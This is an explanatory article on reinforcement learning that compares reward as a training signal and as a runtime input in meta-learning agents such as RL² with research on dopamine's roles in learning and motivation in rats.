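# Reward as a runtime input: meta-reinforcement learning, reward-conditioned policies and the comparison with dopamine

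## How reward trains a network, and when the network can see it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a conversation with a user. At each step the agent receives an observation and produces an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a single number that scores the result. Most systems use the reward only during training, when an algorithm uses it to adjust the agent. Some designs also give the agent the reward, or a number standing for it, as an input while it acts, which can change what the agent does next without further training.

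The policy is the part of the agent that turns observations into actions. In modern systems it is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose multipliers, called weights, determine how likely each action is after a given observation. Training adjusts the weights to make the return as large as possible. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) defines the return as the sum of all rewards in an episode, which is one run from start to finish. In chess, the reward might be 0 for every move before the last, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the return is the result of the game. Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), the factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which favours getting there sooner.

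### One update, worked by hand

Policy-gradient methods change the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The basic version is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined by the rule

Δw = α × (r − b) × ∂ ln π(a | x) / ∂w

Here Δw is the change to a weight, α is a small positive number that sets the step size, r is the reward, and b is a baseline, which can be zero for now. The last factor measures how much a slight increase in this weight would have raised the log probability of the action a that the policy took, given the input x. The name supposedly abbreviates "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility", though *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to training language models, suggests that the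 name was probably chosen first.

The smallest possible policy is one unit with one weight, which could decide whether to press a lever when a lamp is on. The lamp gives the input x = 1. The unit computes a probability of pressing, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx)), and a random draw with that probability determines whether it presses. Williams shows that for this unit the rule reduces to Δw = α r (y − p) x, where y is 1 for a press and 0 for no press.

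Suppose the weight starts at 0, so p = 0.5, and α is 0.5. If the draw is a press and the reward is 1, the update is 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.25. The weight becomes 0.25, and the probability of pressing next time rises to 0.562. If the reward had been 0, the weight would not have changed. If it had been −1, the probability would have dropped to 0.438.

The choice depended on the lamp, the weight and a random draw. The reward was used only afterwards, as a multiplier on the change to the weight. If the reward for pressing the lever rises from 1 to 4, the probability of a press on the next trial is still 0.562, because the formula for p does not include the reward. The probability rises to about 0.755 only after a press has produced the larger reward and the training rule has run again. If training has already stopped, the probability stays at 0.562.

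Williams's original description has the environment's reward signal "broadcast to all units in the net", but the units use it only to modify their weights, not to compute their outputs. In this sense, an ordinary policy network does not receive its reward. Whether such training can still produce a network that pursues reward is a separate, disputed question.

Williams also proved that, with the same α for every weight, the average update points in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In the lever example, if pressing gives a reward of 1 and holding back gives 0, the expected reward is p, and its slope with respect to the weight is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The update is 0.25 half the time and zero otherwise, so it averages 0.125, which is α times the slope.

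Most real tasks last longer than one step, and in those tasks the return from each step onwards has to replace r. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) warn in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that using the immediate reward instead will in general teach a worse policy. The immediate reward is safe to use in bandit problems, such as the lever example, where the agent picks repeatedly among a few options with unknown payoffs and its picks affect nothing else. The same method trains language models on a larger scale. The actions are the pieces of text the model produces, and the reward is usually a score from a second model trained to rate answers. This score multiplies the gradient but does not appear in the model's input text.

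### Critics, baselines and advantages

REINFORCE is noisy. If a chess program plays a perfect opening but blunders in the middle game and loses, REINFORCE makes every opening move less likely. These errors average out over enough games, but they waste a lot of experience, and most later methods are attempts to reduce that waste.

The baseline b is the simplest of them. In the lever example, suppose b is 0.5, the agent's average reward. A press now gives an update of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125, and holding back gives 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) × (0 − 0.5), which is also 0.125. The average update is the same as before, but the noise is gone, though in real problems some always remains. A baseline leaves the average unchanged so long as it does not depend on the action the agent has just taken.

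A better baseline varies with the situation, and learning one is the job of the critic. In actor-critic methods the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network, or a second output of the same network, that predicts the return from the current state. Subtract the critic's prediction from what an action turned out to be worth, and the result is the advantage: how much better the action did than the policy usually does from there. A common one-step estimate is

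advantage ≈ r + V(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the critic's prediction and the discount is left out. Suppose the critic puts a chess position at 0.5, and after a move and the opponent's reply it puts the new position at 0.7. No reward has arrived, yet the advantage is 0.2, and training makes that move more likely. This quantity is a reward prediction error, the difference between what came (plus what can now be expected) and what the critic had predicted.

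The policy does not receive a reward signal, even though the system computes prediction errors. The advantage serves as a weight in the policy's loss, the quantity that training minimises between rounds of acting, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a baseline is "not an extra reward". The same holds for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor to REINFORCE. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and stops pushing the probability further once that ratio has moved too far from 1, by default 20 per cent. If a good action had a probability of 0.5 when the agent took it, PPO stops raising that probability at 0.6 until the agent has collected fresh experience.

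The critic is usually "only used during training and discarded at inference time", as Jaeger and Geiger put it. They point out that designers can therefore give it information the policy will never have, such as the correct answer or the full state of a simulator. Fox and Loewenstein write, about models of animal behaviour, that a policy-gradient agent needs value estimates to learn but not to act.

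Learning to predict return can also affect how a system chooses actions. The actor and critic often share most of their layers, so training the critic also shapes the features the policy uses. Q-learning methods have no separate policy network and pick the action with the highest predicted return. Game-playing programs that search ahead use a value network at every move. In all these cases, trained weights compute the predicted value from the observation, so changing the actual reward without changing the weights or observations leaves the prediction the same.

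### How behaviour can change while the weights do not

The lever unit has no memory, so the same lamp and the same weight always give the same probability. A recurrent network computes, besides its output, a set of numbers called the hidden state, which it carries over to the next step and combines with the next input. Its action therefore depends on what has happened so far as well as the current input. In Murphy's general scheme, the agent updates an internal state after every observation, and a learning algorithm may separately update the weights on a slower timescale.

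Suppose there are now two levers, left and right. The network's input is the last reward, multiplied by −1 if it came from the right lever. (Real designs supply the reward and the last action separately, and the network learns to combine them during training.) The hidden state h is a single number. At each step the network halves h, adds the new input, then chooses left with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2h)).

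At the start h = 0, and the network picks each lever with probability 0.5. It happens to pick left and receives a reward of 1, so h rises to 1 and the probability of left to 0.88. Left gives a reward of 1 again, which raises h to 1.5 and the probability to 0.95. Then left gives no reward, h falls to 0.75, and the probability drops to 0.82. An observer could fairly say from these choices that the agent is learning which lever is good, even though its weights, the one-half and the 2, have not changed.

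Reward can reach a network by two routes at once. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) built agents whose recurrent network receives the most recent reward as an input, while the training algorithm uses the same reward to adjust the weights. After training, they switched the algorithm off, but the network kept receiving reward as an input.

### Four ways for reward to get in

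The most direct way to show an agent its reward is to include the reward it has just earned in its next input. In RL² (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the policy receives the current state, the last action, the last reward and a flag saying whether the episode has ended. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes. The agent uses reward as evidence about which task it is facing.

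Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), modelling the brain's prefrontal cortex, replaced their network's reward input with the reward prediction error and got comparable behaviour on the same tasks. Unlike the reward itself, the error is close to zero when the critic predicts the reward accurately. If pulling a lever gives a reward of 1 and the critic predicted 0.9, the error is only 0.1.

A target return is the total reward the user wants the agent to earn, given to the policy as an input before the agent has earned anything. The policy has been trained on past episodes labelled with their returns, so it produces the kind of actions that went with that total in training. If the user asks for 10 and the agent then collects 3, the input falls to 7, which is called the return-to-go. This input is closer to an instruction than to a report, although its later values depend on the reward the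 agent has received.

Finally, reward can appear as text. A language model's context, the text it takes as input, may include a score for its previous answer, a record of several attempts with their scores, or a description of how a grader will mark the work. The model has no special channel for this information, so it processes a score of 3 out of 10 like any other text. The score's effect depends on how the model has been trained to respond to such text.

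A network can also receive information about reward without a dedicated input for it. Many video games show the score on the screen, so an agent that plays from the pixels sees the score too. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick observe that in animals, too, any signal that reliably accompanies reward would serve, such as the taste of juice. Checking a network's design for an input labelled "reward" is therefore not enough to rule out that the network can see its reward.

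### The frozen-weight test

The frozen-weight test is a fairly clean way to find out whether a reward signal affects a network at runtime. The experimenter trains the network, fixes its weights, then raises, lowers, delays or cuts off the reward signal, keeping everything else the same, and observes how the network's behaviour changes. Since the weights are fixed, any change in behaviour has to come through the network's activity. Wang and colleagues ran a version of this test on their 2018 model. They raised or lowered the prediction-error input while the weights stayed constant, and the network's choices shifted.

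Changing a trained network's reward input while holding its weights fixed shows how the network uses that input. Retraining without the input shows only whether some network could do the task without it. If a policy receives no information about reward, either directly or through its observations, changing the reward while the weights are fixed cannot change its behavior.

A positive result is harder to interpret. In the two-lever example, doubling the first reward signal from 1 to 2 raises the probability of choosing left from 0.88 to 0.98, with the weights unchanged. Reward may now matter more to the agent, or the agent may care about reward exactly as much as before and treat the larger number as stronger evidence that left is the better lever. For the comparison with animals, a motivational channel must change choice or effort immediately, and the change must depend on how much the agent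 currently values reward. Freezing the weights establishes only that the change is immediate.

Dopamine in an animal's brain helps to train synapses, but it can also change how much the animal wants something now, before any learning. A reward input to an artificial network might have something like this second effect, or it might only supply information about the task and what to aim for. The answer may well depend on the design.

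## What dopamine does while an animal is acting

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to alter the activity of others. Many of these neurons sit in the ventral tegmental area (VTA) of the midbrain and send fibres to the nucleus accumbens, a forebrain region involved in deciding whether a reward is worth the work. In the 1970s researchers learned to destroy the dopamine pathways selectively, and the animals moved very little afterwards. According to Berke's (2018) review, *What does dopamine mean?*, rats without dopamine can still swim in cold water. They also eat food placed in their mouths and show signs of enjoying it, but they will not exert themselves to get it.

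That looks like a loss of motivation. The best-known theory of dopamine, however, has been about learning since the 1990s, and researchers have debated the two ideas throughout that time. An artificial agent's training rule already does something like dopamine's role in learning, so the comparison with a runtime reward input depends on dopamine's role in motivation.

### The case that dopamine teaches

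The reward prediction error in the previous section left out the discount. With the discount factor γ restored, the temporal-difference RPE is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

with r and V as before. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(current state), so that its prediction is a little better next time.

Suppose a light comes on and a monkey receives a juice reward of 1 a moment later. For simplicity, γ is 1. At first every V is 0, so the light causes no error and the juice causes an error of 1. After many trials the light has a value of 1. The juice now causes an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the light, which the monkey could not predict, causes an error of 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. If the juice does not arrive, the error is −1.

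Dopamine cells generally fire in bursts when an unexpected stimulus signals reward, and often stop responding once the animal has come to expect the stimulus. In *Dissociable dopamine dynamics for learning and motivation*, Mohebi, Pettibone and colleagues (2019) found that these cells in rats responded strongly to the click of a food hopper when it came at random times, and less strongly the better a preceding tone predicted it. In a separate decision task, the cells paused when a reward did not come, but the size of the pause depended little on how much reward the rat had been expecting.

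There is also a plausible mechanism by which dopamine could affect learning. Berke cites work on the striatum, the larger structure that includes the accumbens, in which a small spine on a neuron grows if an incoming signal coincides with electrical activity in the receiving cell and a release of dopamine. Dopamine would then determine which recently active connections are strengthened, much as the reward in REINFORCE multiplies the change to a weight.

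A learning account can explain some apparent losses of motivation. If the brain treats missing dopamine as a constant negative error, the values of all actions drift towards zero and the animal gradually stops acting. Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, apply similar reasoning to a maze experiment in which one arm holds four food pellets behind a barrier and the other holds one pellet with no barrier. Hungry rats usually climb the barrier, but rats with depleted accumbens dopamine come to prefer the easy arm. They may have become unwilling to make the effort, but a weaker teaching signal could also explain the change. If the depletion halves that signal, the rat learns to value four pellets as it once valued two, and one pellet as it once valued half a pellet. The advantage of climbing shrinks from 3 pellets to 1.5, which may no longer outweigh the effort. Niv and colleagues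 predict that on its first trial after the depletion, before any relearning, a rat should still choose the barrier, but more slowly.

To show that dopamine motivates, then, an experiment has to catch a change in behaviour before the animal could have learned anything.

### Changing dopamine in the middle of a trial

Berke describes an experiment of this kind from his own laboratory. A light came on at a port in the wall of a box, and the rat could start a trial by putting its nose into the port. After a short wait, it chose left or right. Each side delivered a sugar pellet with its own probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and the probabilities occasionally changed without warning. Rats started sooner when more of their recent trials had been rewarded.

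The researchers had altered the rats' VTA dopamine neurons so that laser light through an implanted fibre made them fire. On 30 per cent of trials, they stimulated the neurons for half a second, either at the starting light or at the outcome of the choice. Stimulation at the outcome had the teaching effect, making the six rats more likely to repeat their choice on the next trial whether or not they had received a pellet. Stimulation at the starting light had no effect on later choices, but rats that were not already waiting at the port started that same trial sooner. In the four rats tracked on video, the median delay fell from 2.64 to 2.16 seconds. The rats were more likely to set off, but they did not run faster.

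The same burst of dopamine therefore affected either learning or motivation, depending on when it occurred. The effect on motivation was modest and depended on what the rat was doing. Rats already waiting at the port became slightly slower. Because the burst was artificial, it shows only what dopamine can do, not what it normally does as a rat starts working.

Mohebi and colleagues used much the same task to compare the firing of dopamine cells with the release of dopamine at the ends of their fibres. They measured release at ten sites in the accumbens of seven rats, using dLight, a protein that glows more brightly when dopamine binds to it. Release rose as the rats approached the starting port and again as they approached the food. At all ten sites, it followed the current value more closely than it followed prediction errors. Value here means the reward the rat could expect from that moment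 on, discounted for the wait.

The firing was different in the 27 VTA cells that the researchers could identify as dopamine neurons. These cells fired in bursts at the light and at the click of the food hopper, but their firing did not rise while the rats approached. Their average firing rate also did not change between periods when rewards were plentiful and periods when they were scarce. Mohebi and colleagues concluded that bursts of firing serve learning, while something local to the accumbens adjusts dopamine release to drive motivation. As an example of such local control, Berke notes that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, can influence dopamine release in the accumbens even when the VTA is inactive.

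The comparison is limited because the cell recordings and release measurements came from different rats, and a single rat supplied more than half of the cells. Mohebi and colleagues also accept that dopamine cells they did not record might carry the missing signal. The evidence for the climb itself is stronger. *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) reports that accumbens dopamine rose as rats foraging in a changing maze ran towards a reward port, in proportion to the value of each place along the way.

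### The lever that predicted disgusting salt

In these experiments, the value of a sugar pellet stayed roughly constant. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) instead changed how much the reward was worth to the animal, without changing what it had learned.

They trained 12 rats with three metal levers that slid into the cage, each with its own sound. After one lever appeared, a tube delivered a pulse of salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. After another appeared, the tube delivered sugar solution. The third lever predicted nothing. The rats did not have to press anything. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

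After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. The rats had never been in that state, because laboratory food contains plenty of salt. The next day the salt lever appeared with no salt after it, so the rats' only experience of strong salt was still of finding it disgusting. The first time the lever appeared that day, they approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pushed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing.

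This experiment comes close to a frozen-weight test, although researchers can't freeze a rat's synapses. The rats already knew that the lever meant salt, and the injections changed only their bodies, without teaching them anything more about the lever. Several days later, when the rats had recovered their sodium, the lever attracted them much less.

The evidence is weakest on dopamine, which Robinson and Berridge did not measure. In another 21 rats they measured Fos, a protein that builds up in neurons after strong activity. The combination of salt lever and salt hunger raised Fos by more than 450 per cent in the VTA and by up to 1,700 per cent in part of the accumbens, compared with rats in a normal state. The increase shows that the circuit was active but not how much dopamine it released.

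*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings from dopamine neurons in the VTA while rats tasted salt. Activity fell below its resting level in rats with normal sodium, but in depleted rats it peaked even higher than it had for sugar. Because the rats were already tasting the salt, this result does not show what happens before a reward arrives. To study that earlier moment, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, trained rats to expect food after a cue, then let them eat their fill. The cue now released less dopamine in the accumbens, although the rats had not yet experienced the cue followed by food they no longer wanted. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats choose between food and sugar solution. After they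 had filled up on food, dopamine fell for food and rose for sugar, and it returned to the old pattern once they were hungry again.

So an animal's needs change its dopamine, and dopamine changes behaviour immediately, though different experiments established these two effects. The flexibility also has a limit. Robinson and Berridge mention earlier studies in which salt-starved rats did not return to an action that used to produce salt until they had tasted salt in their new state. Animals seem able to adjust without that taste when there is a cue they can see and approach.

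### Incentive salience

Berridge and his colleagues distinguish "liking" a reward, the pleasure of getting it, from "wanting" it. They call wanting "incentive salience", a quality that makes a cue or a reward attractive and draws the animal towards it. The two normally occur together, but the theory holds that they can separate, as when an addict craves a drug that no longer gives much pleasure.

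Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the idea into the terms of reinforcement learning. They start from the learned value of a cue and add a factor κ (kappa) for the present state of the body and brain:

wanting = f(r, κ) + γV(next state)

Here r is the reward the animal has learned to associate with the cue. The function f is either κ × r or r + log κ. When κ is 1, both give the ordinary learned value. Hunger or a stimulant drug raises κ above 1 and a full stomach lowers it below 1, but the stored values of r and V do not change.

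Explaining the salt experiment requires the version with the logarithm. If a salt lever has a learned value of −1.3 and salt hunger raises κ to 5, then, ignoring anything that comes later, multiplication gives −6.5 and the rat should avoid the lever even more. Adding the natural logarithm of κ instead gives −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31, so the rat should approach it. When κ returns to 1, the value returns to −1.3 without any unlearning. Robinson and Berridge's rats returned only partly to their earlier behavior, possibly because by then they had experienced salt as pleasant.

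Each need has its own κ. A lack of sodium raises the value of a salt cue, but the value of a cue that predicts nothing stays at zero. This matches how the rats behaved towards the three levers.

Zhang and colleagues also describe an experiment that involves dopamine more directly. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue and the second to sugar. The first cue should produce the largest prediction error, because everything after it is predictable. The second cue, right before the sugar, should produce the most wanting, and the sugar should produce the most pleasure. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum, which receives output from the accumbens. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, strengthened the response to the second cue in particular, as did a past course of the drug, which leaves the dopamine system oversensitive.

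This theory is still loose. The equation doesn't determine how large κ should be for a given lack of sodium, and Zhang and colleagues choose between multiplying and adding according to whether the value has to change sign, which they know from the result. The model's one firm prediction is that wanting changes before any relearning. Earlier models that equated wanting with a stored prediction could not produce the salt-starved rats' behaviour on that first trial.

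### How fast to work

Incentive salience concerns what attracts the animal. Niv and colleagues ask how quickly it should act. Their simulated rat picks an action, such as pressing a lever, and also a delay τ within which to complete it. Acting fast is tiring, which costs C/τ, where C is larger for more strenuous actions. Acting slowly wastes time in which the rat could have been earning, and this costs Rτ, where R is its average net reward per second. The best delay makes the total

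C/τ + Rτ

as small as possible. The slope of this expression is −C/τ² + R, and setting it to zero gives

best τ = √(C/R)

If C is 4 and R is 1, the best delay is 2 seconds, which gives the lowest total, 4/2 + 1 × 2 = 4. A delay of 1 second or 4 seconds gives a total of 5. The best delay drops to 1 second if rewards become four times as plentiful, making R 4, and grows to 4 seconds if R falls to 0.25. The formula is exact when food depends on the number of presses. When food depends on the time that has passed, the algebra is more complicated, but a higher reward rate still means faster action.

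The formula does not include the action's own payoff, so a hungry rat should do everything faster, including grooming, because each second of grooming keeps it from food that is now worth more. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry animals seem generally restless.

They propose that tonic dopamine, the background level as distinct from short bursts, represents R. To imitate a loss of dopamine, they cut R by 60 per cent and left the rest of the model unchanged. In the example above, this would raise the best delay from 2 to about 3.2 seconds. The simulated rats pressed less, especially when each pellet required many presses, as in real rats with damaged accumbens dopamine. In the model, the lesion slows every press, but when each pellet requires few presses, rats spend most of the session eating, which hides the difference.

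A change in R immediately alters how fast the animal acts, but not which action it chooses. If a rat that has been pressing for food becomes thirsty instead of hungry, in the model it needs new experience before it switches to the action that brings water. Niv and colleagues consider this a fair description of habits. The model does not account for the salt-starved rats, which headed straight for one particular lever.

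The formula has held up better than the proposal about background dopamine. Mohebi and colleagues found no separate slow signal. With faster instruments, they saw that dopamine levels that had seemed to drift over minutes consisted of quick rises and falls within each trial. Berke argues that averaging over these is enough to produce the link with reward rate. In people, *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the account with two tasks about effort and found that dopamine affects vigour, but not through the cost of lost time. Dopamine's connection with effort itself is much less controversial. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a review, describes many experiments in which rodents with less dopamine activity choose an inferior food that is easy to get over a better one they would have to work for, although they can still tell the two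 apart.

### Are the ramps prediction errors after all?

The slow climb of dopamine as an animal approaches a reward is the most disputed evidence. Under the standard theory, a familiar approach should produce no prediction errors. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1, the correct values for the last three places on the path are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Value rises, but the error from the first place to the second is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and the next error is also 0. The climbing dopamine therefore looks like value rather than prediction error.

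A dopamine ramp could still be a prediction error. If the animal's value estimates rise more steeply, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, and the discount factor is 0.9, the errors are 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2 and then 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. Anything that keeps the estimates this steep would therefore make the prediction error ramp up too. Mohebi and colleagues reply that the ramps grow within a few successive rewards while the responses to cues shrink, which is hard to explain by a fixed distortion in how the animal represents the path.

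Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, used virtual reality to test whether dopamine ramps reflect value or prediction error. If the scene suddenly jumps forward, moving the animal closer to the reward, a value signal should rise and stay high, whereas a prediction error should spike and fade. They concluded that the ramps are prediction errors. They also found ramps in the firing of dopamine cells, which conflicts with the view that ramps arise only locally in the accumbens.

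Recent work suggests that part of the disagreement arises because studies recorded from different places. In a 2025 conference abstract, de Jong, Liang and Lammel describe ramps in medial VTA cells and in dopamine release in the medial accumbens. Cells in the lateral VTA, where Mohebi and colleagues recorded, instead follow how fast the ramp is changing. A 2026 preprint, *Continuous Temporal Difference Learning as a Unifying Theory of Dopamine Function*, tries to explain dopamine without a separate value signal. It assumes that the brain quickly works out changes in value from a model of the world, while a slower store of learned values lags behind. In its account, this produces bursts, background levels and ramps, and explains why ramps fade as an animal learns a route. The preprint confirms these predictions in two independent datasets.

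Other researchers have proposed that dopamine sets the learning rate, the α in the REINFORCE rule. It would then control how much the animal learns from an action, while other signals set the direction of learning. On this view, too, dopamine mainly affects later behaviour.

This dispute matters less for the comparison with machines than one might expect, because it is mostly about what dopamine encodes, whereas a motivational channel depends on what dopamine does once it is released. A dopamine signal that encodes prediction error could still make an animal start sooner. Even if Kim and colleagues are right about every ramp, the rats in Berke's laboratory started their trials earlier when a laser raised their dopamine.

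How the receiving neurons distinguish dopamine's two roles is unknown. Berke suggests that acetylcholine, a chemical released by certain cells in the striatum, acts as a switch. It normally suppresses changes in synapses, but the cells that release it pause for about 150 milliseconds when something surprising happens. Dopamine could drive learning during the pause and would affect only current behaviour the rest of the time. Berke calls the idea speculative and incomplete.

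### Four properties to look for in a machine

None of these experiments shows everything that the word "motivation" suggests. Nobody has demonstrated all of it in a single rat, so it would be unfair to require it of a network. But the results do identify four properties that researchers can check separately in an artificial agent.

The signal should change behaviour immediately, with the weights fixed. The frozen-weight test covers this, and it is the easiest property to satisfy.

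A signal that works like dopamine should affect effort as well as choice. Many artificial agents cannot show this, because all their actions require the same effort and take one step. The experimenter has to let the agent work faster or persist longer in exchange for some penalty, then test whether a stronger signal makes it accept a larger penalty. A signal that only moves the agent from the left lever to the right one affects choice but not effort.

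If a network has a signal that acts like dopamine, that signal should affect its behavior before the reward arrives. In rats, dopamine rises while the animal is still on its way to the food, and an extra burst when the starting light comes on gets it moving even though no pellet is visible. A network that changes its behavior only after a reward may just be updating its estimate of which actions are rewarded.

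Finally, the effect should depend on the agent's current needs. Most agents have no changing needs, since a given reward has the same value in every episode, but some designs reweight learned values by a changing need such as simulated hunger. The test is to change the need while the agent's knowledge of the world stays the same, as Robinson and Berridge did with rats. The rats had no new evidence about what the salt lever predicted, so new evidence cannot explain why they went to it.

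## Recurrent agents that are told their last reward

In November 2016, two groups independently published almost the same design. Duan and colleagues, at Berkeley and OpenAI, called theirs RL², and Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, called theirs deep meta-reinforcement learning. Each group trained a recurrent network with a reward input on a long series of related tasks. A network trained on a single task learns to do that task. If the tasks keep changing in some hidden respect, such as which lever gives a reward, the network has to learn how to work out which task it is facing, often from the reward input alone.

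The design is still in use, though the original agents are now mostly of historical interest. In *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL*, Beck, Xiong and colleagues (2023) call it "perhaps the simplest and most common meta-RL baseline", and researchers were still comparing new methods with it in late 2026.

### Fast learning inside slow learning

Duan and colleagues divide training into trials. At the start of each trial, the program draws a task at random, such as a maze with a hidden target, and the agent gets several episodes in that maze. The hidden state lasts for the whole trial, so the agent can use what it has found out about a maze in later episodes there, but not in other mazes. At each step, the network receives the observation, its last action and the last reward. It needs the last action to tell what the reward was for.

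The training is ordinary policy-gradient learning, except that it maximises the reward from the whole trial. An agent that spends its first episode exploring may earn little in that episode but more over the whole trial than an agent that doesn't explore. Nobody has to program the exploration. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the balance between exploring and exploiting is only implicit in the objective.

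Researchers call the slow adjustment of weights across tasks the outer loop, and the fast change in the hidden state within a task the inner loop. During training, the same reward drives both. Once the weights are frozen, only the inner loop continues.

### The belief calculation for two arms

One of Wang and colleagues' tasks is simple enough to solve by hand. It has two arms, one that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and one that does so with probability 0.25. The agent does not know which is which, so at the start it should assign each arm a probability of 0.5 of being the better one.

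Suppose it pulls the left arm and wins. A win is likely if left is the good arm and unlikely if it is the bad one, so by Bayes' rule

P(left is good | win) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

If it loses instead, the same calculation gives 0.25. After the win, left gives a reward on the next pull with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625 and right with probability 0.375, so the agent should stay with left. After the loss, these probabilities are swapped, so it should switch to right.

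| What has happened | Belief that left is good | Expected pay, left | Expected pay, right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | either |
| Left wins | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | left |
| Left loses | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 | right |
| Right loses | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 | left |
| Left wins twice | 0.90 | 0.700 | 0.300 | left |
| Left wins, then loses | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | either |

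A win on the left or a loss on the right multiplies the odds in favour of left by three, while a loss on the left or a win on the right divides them by three. The agent therefore only has to keep a running count, adding 1 in the first case and subtracting 1 in the second, and choose left whenever the count is above zero. Because the arms are mirror images, pulling either one is equally informative, so the agent never has to give up reward to explore.

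This count is a belief state, a summary of the past that indicates how likely each possible task is. A recurrent network could store it as a single number. The toy two-lever network described earlier tracked it poorly, because it lost half of its evidence at every step and did not update when a reward was missing. Outer-loop training on this task should correct both faults.

### What the 2016 agents could do

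In Wang and colleagues' basic experiment, each of the two arms had a reward probability drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The network had 48 memory units and trained on 20,000 bandits of 100 pulls each. The researchers then froze the weights, tested the network on 300 new bandits and compared it with three standard methods. UCB favours arms it has rarely tried, Thompson sampling acts on a random draw from its current estimates, and the Gittins index gives the best possible play for this kind of problem. The network lost less reward than UCB or Thompson sampling, but more than Gittins. The results are averaged over the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run was presumably worse.

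The group also removed the reward input while keeping everything else the same. Performance fell to chance on every bandit task, even the easiest, in which one arm gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Without the reward, the network receives no information about which arm is better, so no amount of training could have raised performance above chance.

Duan and colleagues ran larger bandits. Their results include these average total rewards over 1,000 test problems:

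| Pulls and arms | Random play | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins (approximate) | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 pulls, 10 arms | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² does as well as the hand-designed methods on short problems but falls behind on the longest. To find out why, the group trained the same network to imitate the Gittins player, and it then did as well as that player. The network could evidently represent the better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it.

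The pattern was similar in randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions. RL² earned more reward than the best other method over 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2), but less over 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). In small mazes that the agent saw only as images, the agent from the best training run took an average of 52.4 steps to reach the target in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. It usually remembered where the target was, but sometimes it forgot and searched the maze again.

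Another of Wang and colleagues' tasks shows more clearly what the reward input does. The agent has eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the arm that gives 5, so 0.2 means arm 2. The trained agent pulls the eleventh arm first, then uses its remaining four pulls on the arm indicated. This earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, whereas trying the ten arms one by one would earn about 11. A reward of 0.9 from the eleventh arm is no more attractive to this agent than 0.2, because each only indicates which arm to pull next. The designers gave every possible reward its own input line, so the network never received the amount as a quantity.

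In another task the agent repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar pictures, one worth 1 and the other worth −1. The first choice is a guess. From the second choice on, a well-trained agent always picks the rewarded picture, even if its first choice was wrong. The penalty is as useful to it as the reward, because either one shows which picture is worth 1.

A reward can make the agent abandon the action that led to it. In the "two-step task", which Wang and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience, button A leads to room 1 three times out of four and to room 2 otherwise, and button B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Suppose the agent presses A, lands in room 2 by the rarer route, and gets a reward. Room 2 is then probably the better room, so B is the better choice, with a 0.66 chance of reward against 0.34 for A. The trained agent switches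 to B, whereas an agent that only strengthened rewarded actions would press A again.

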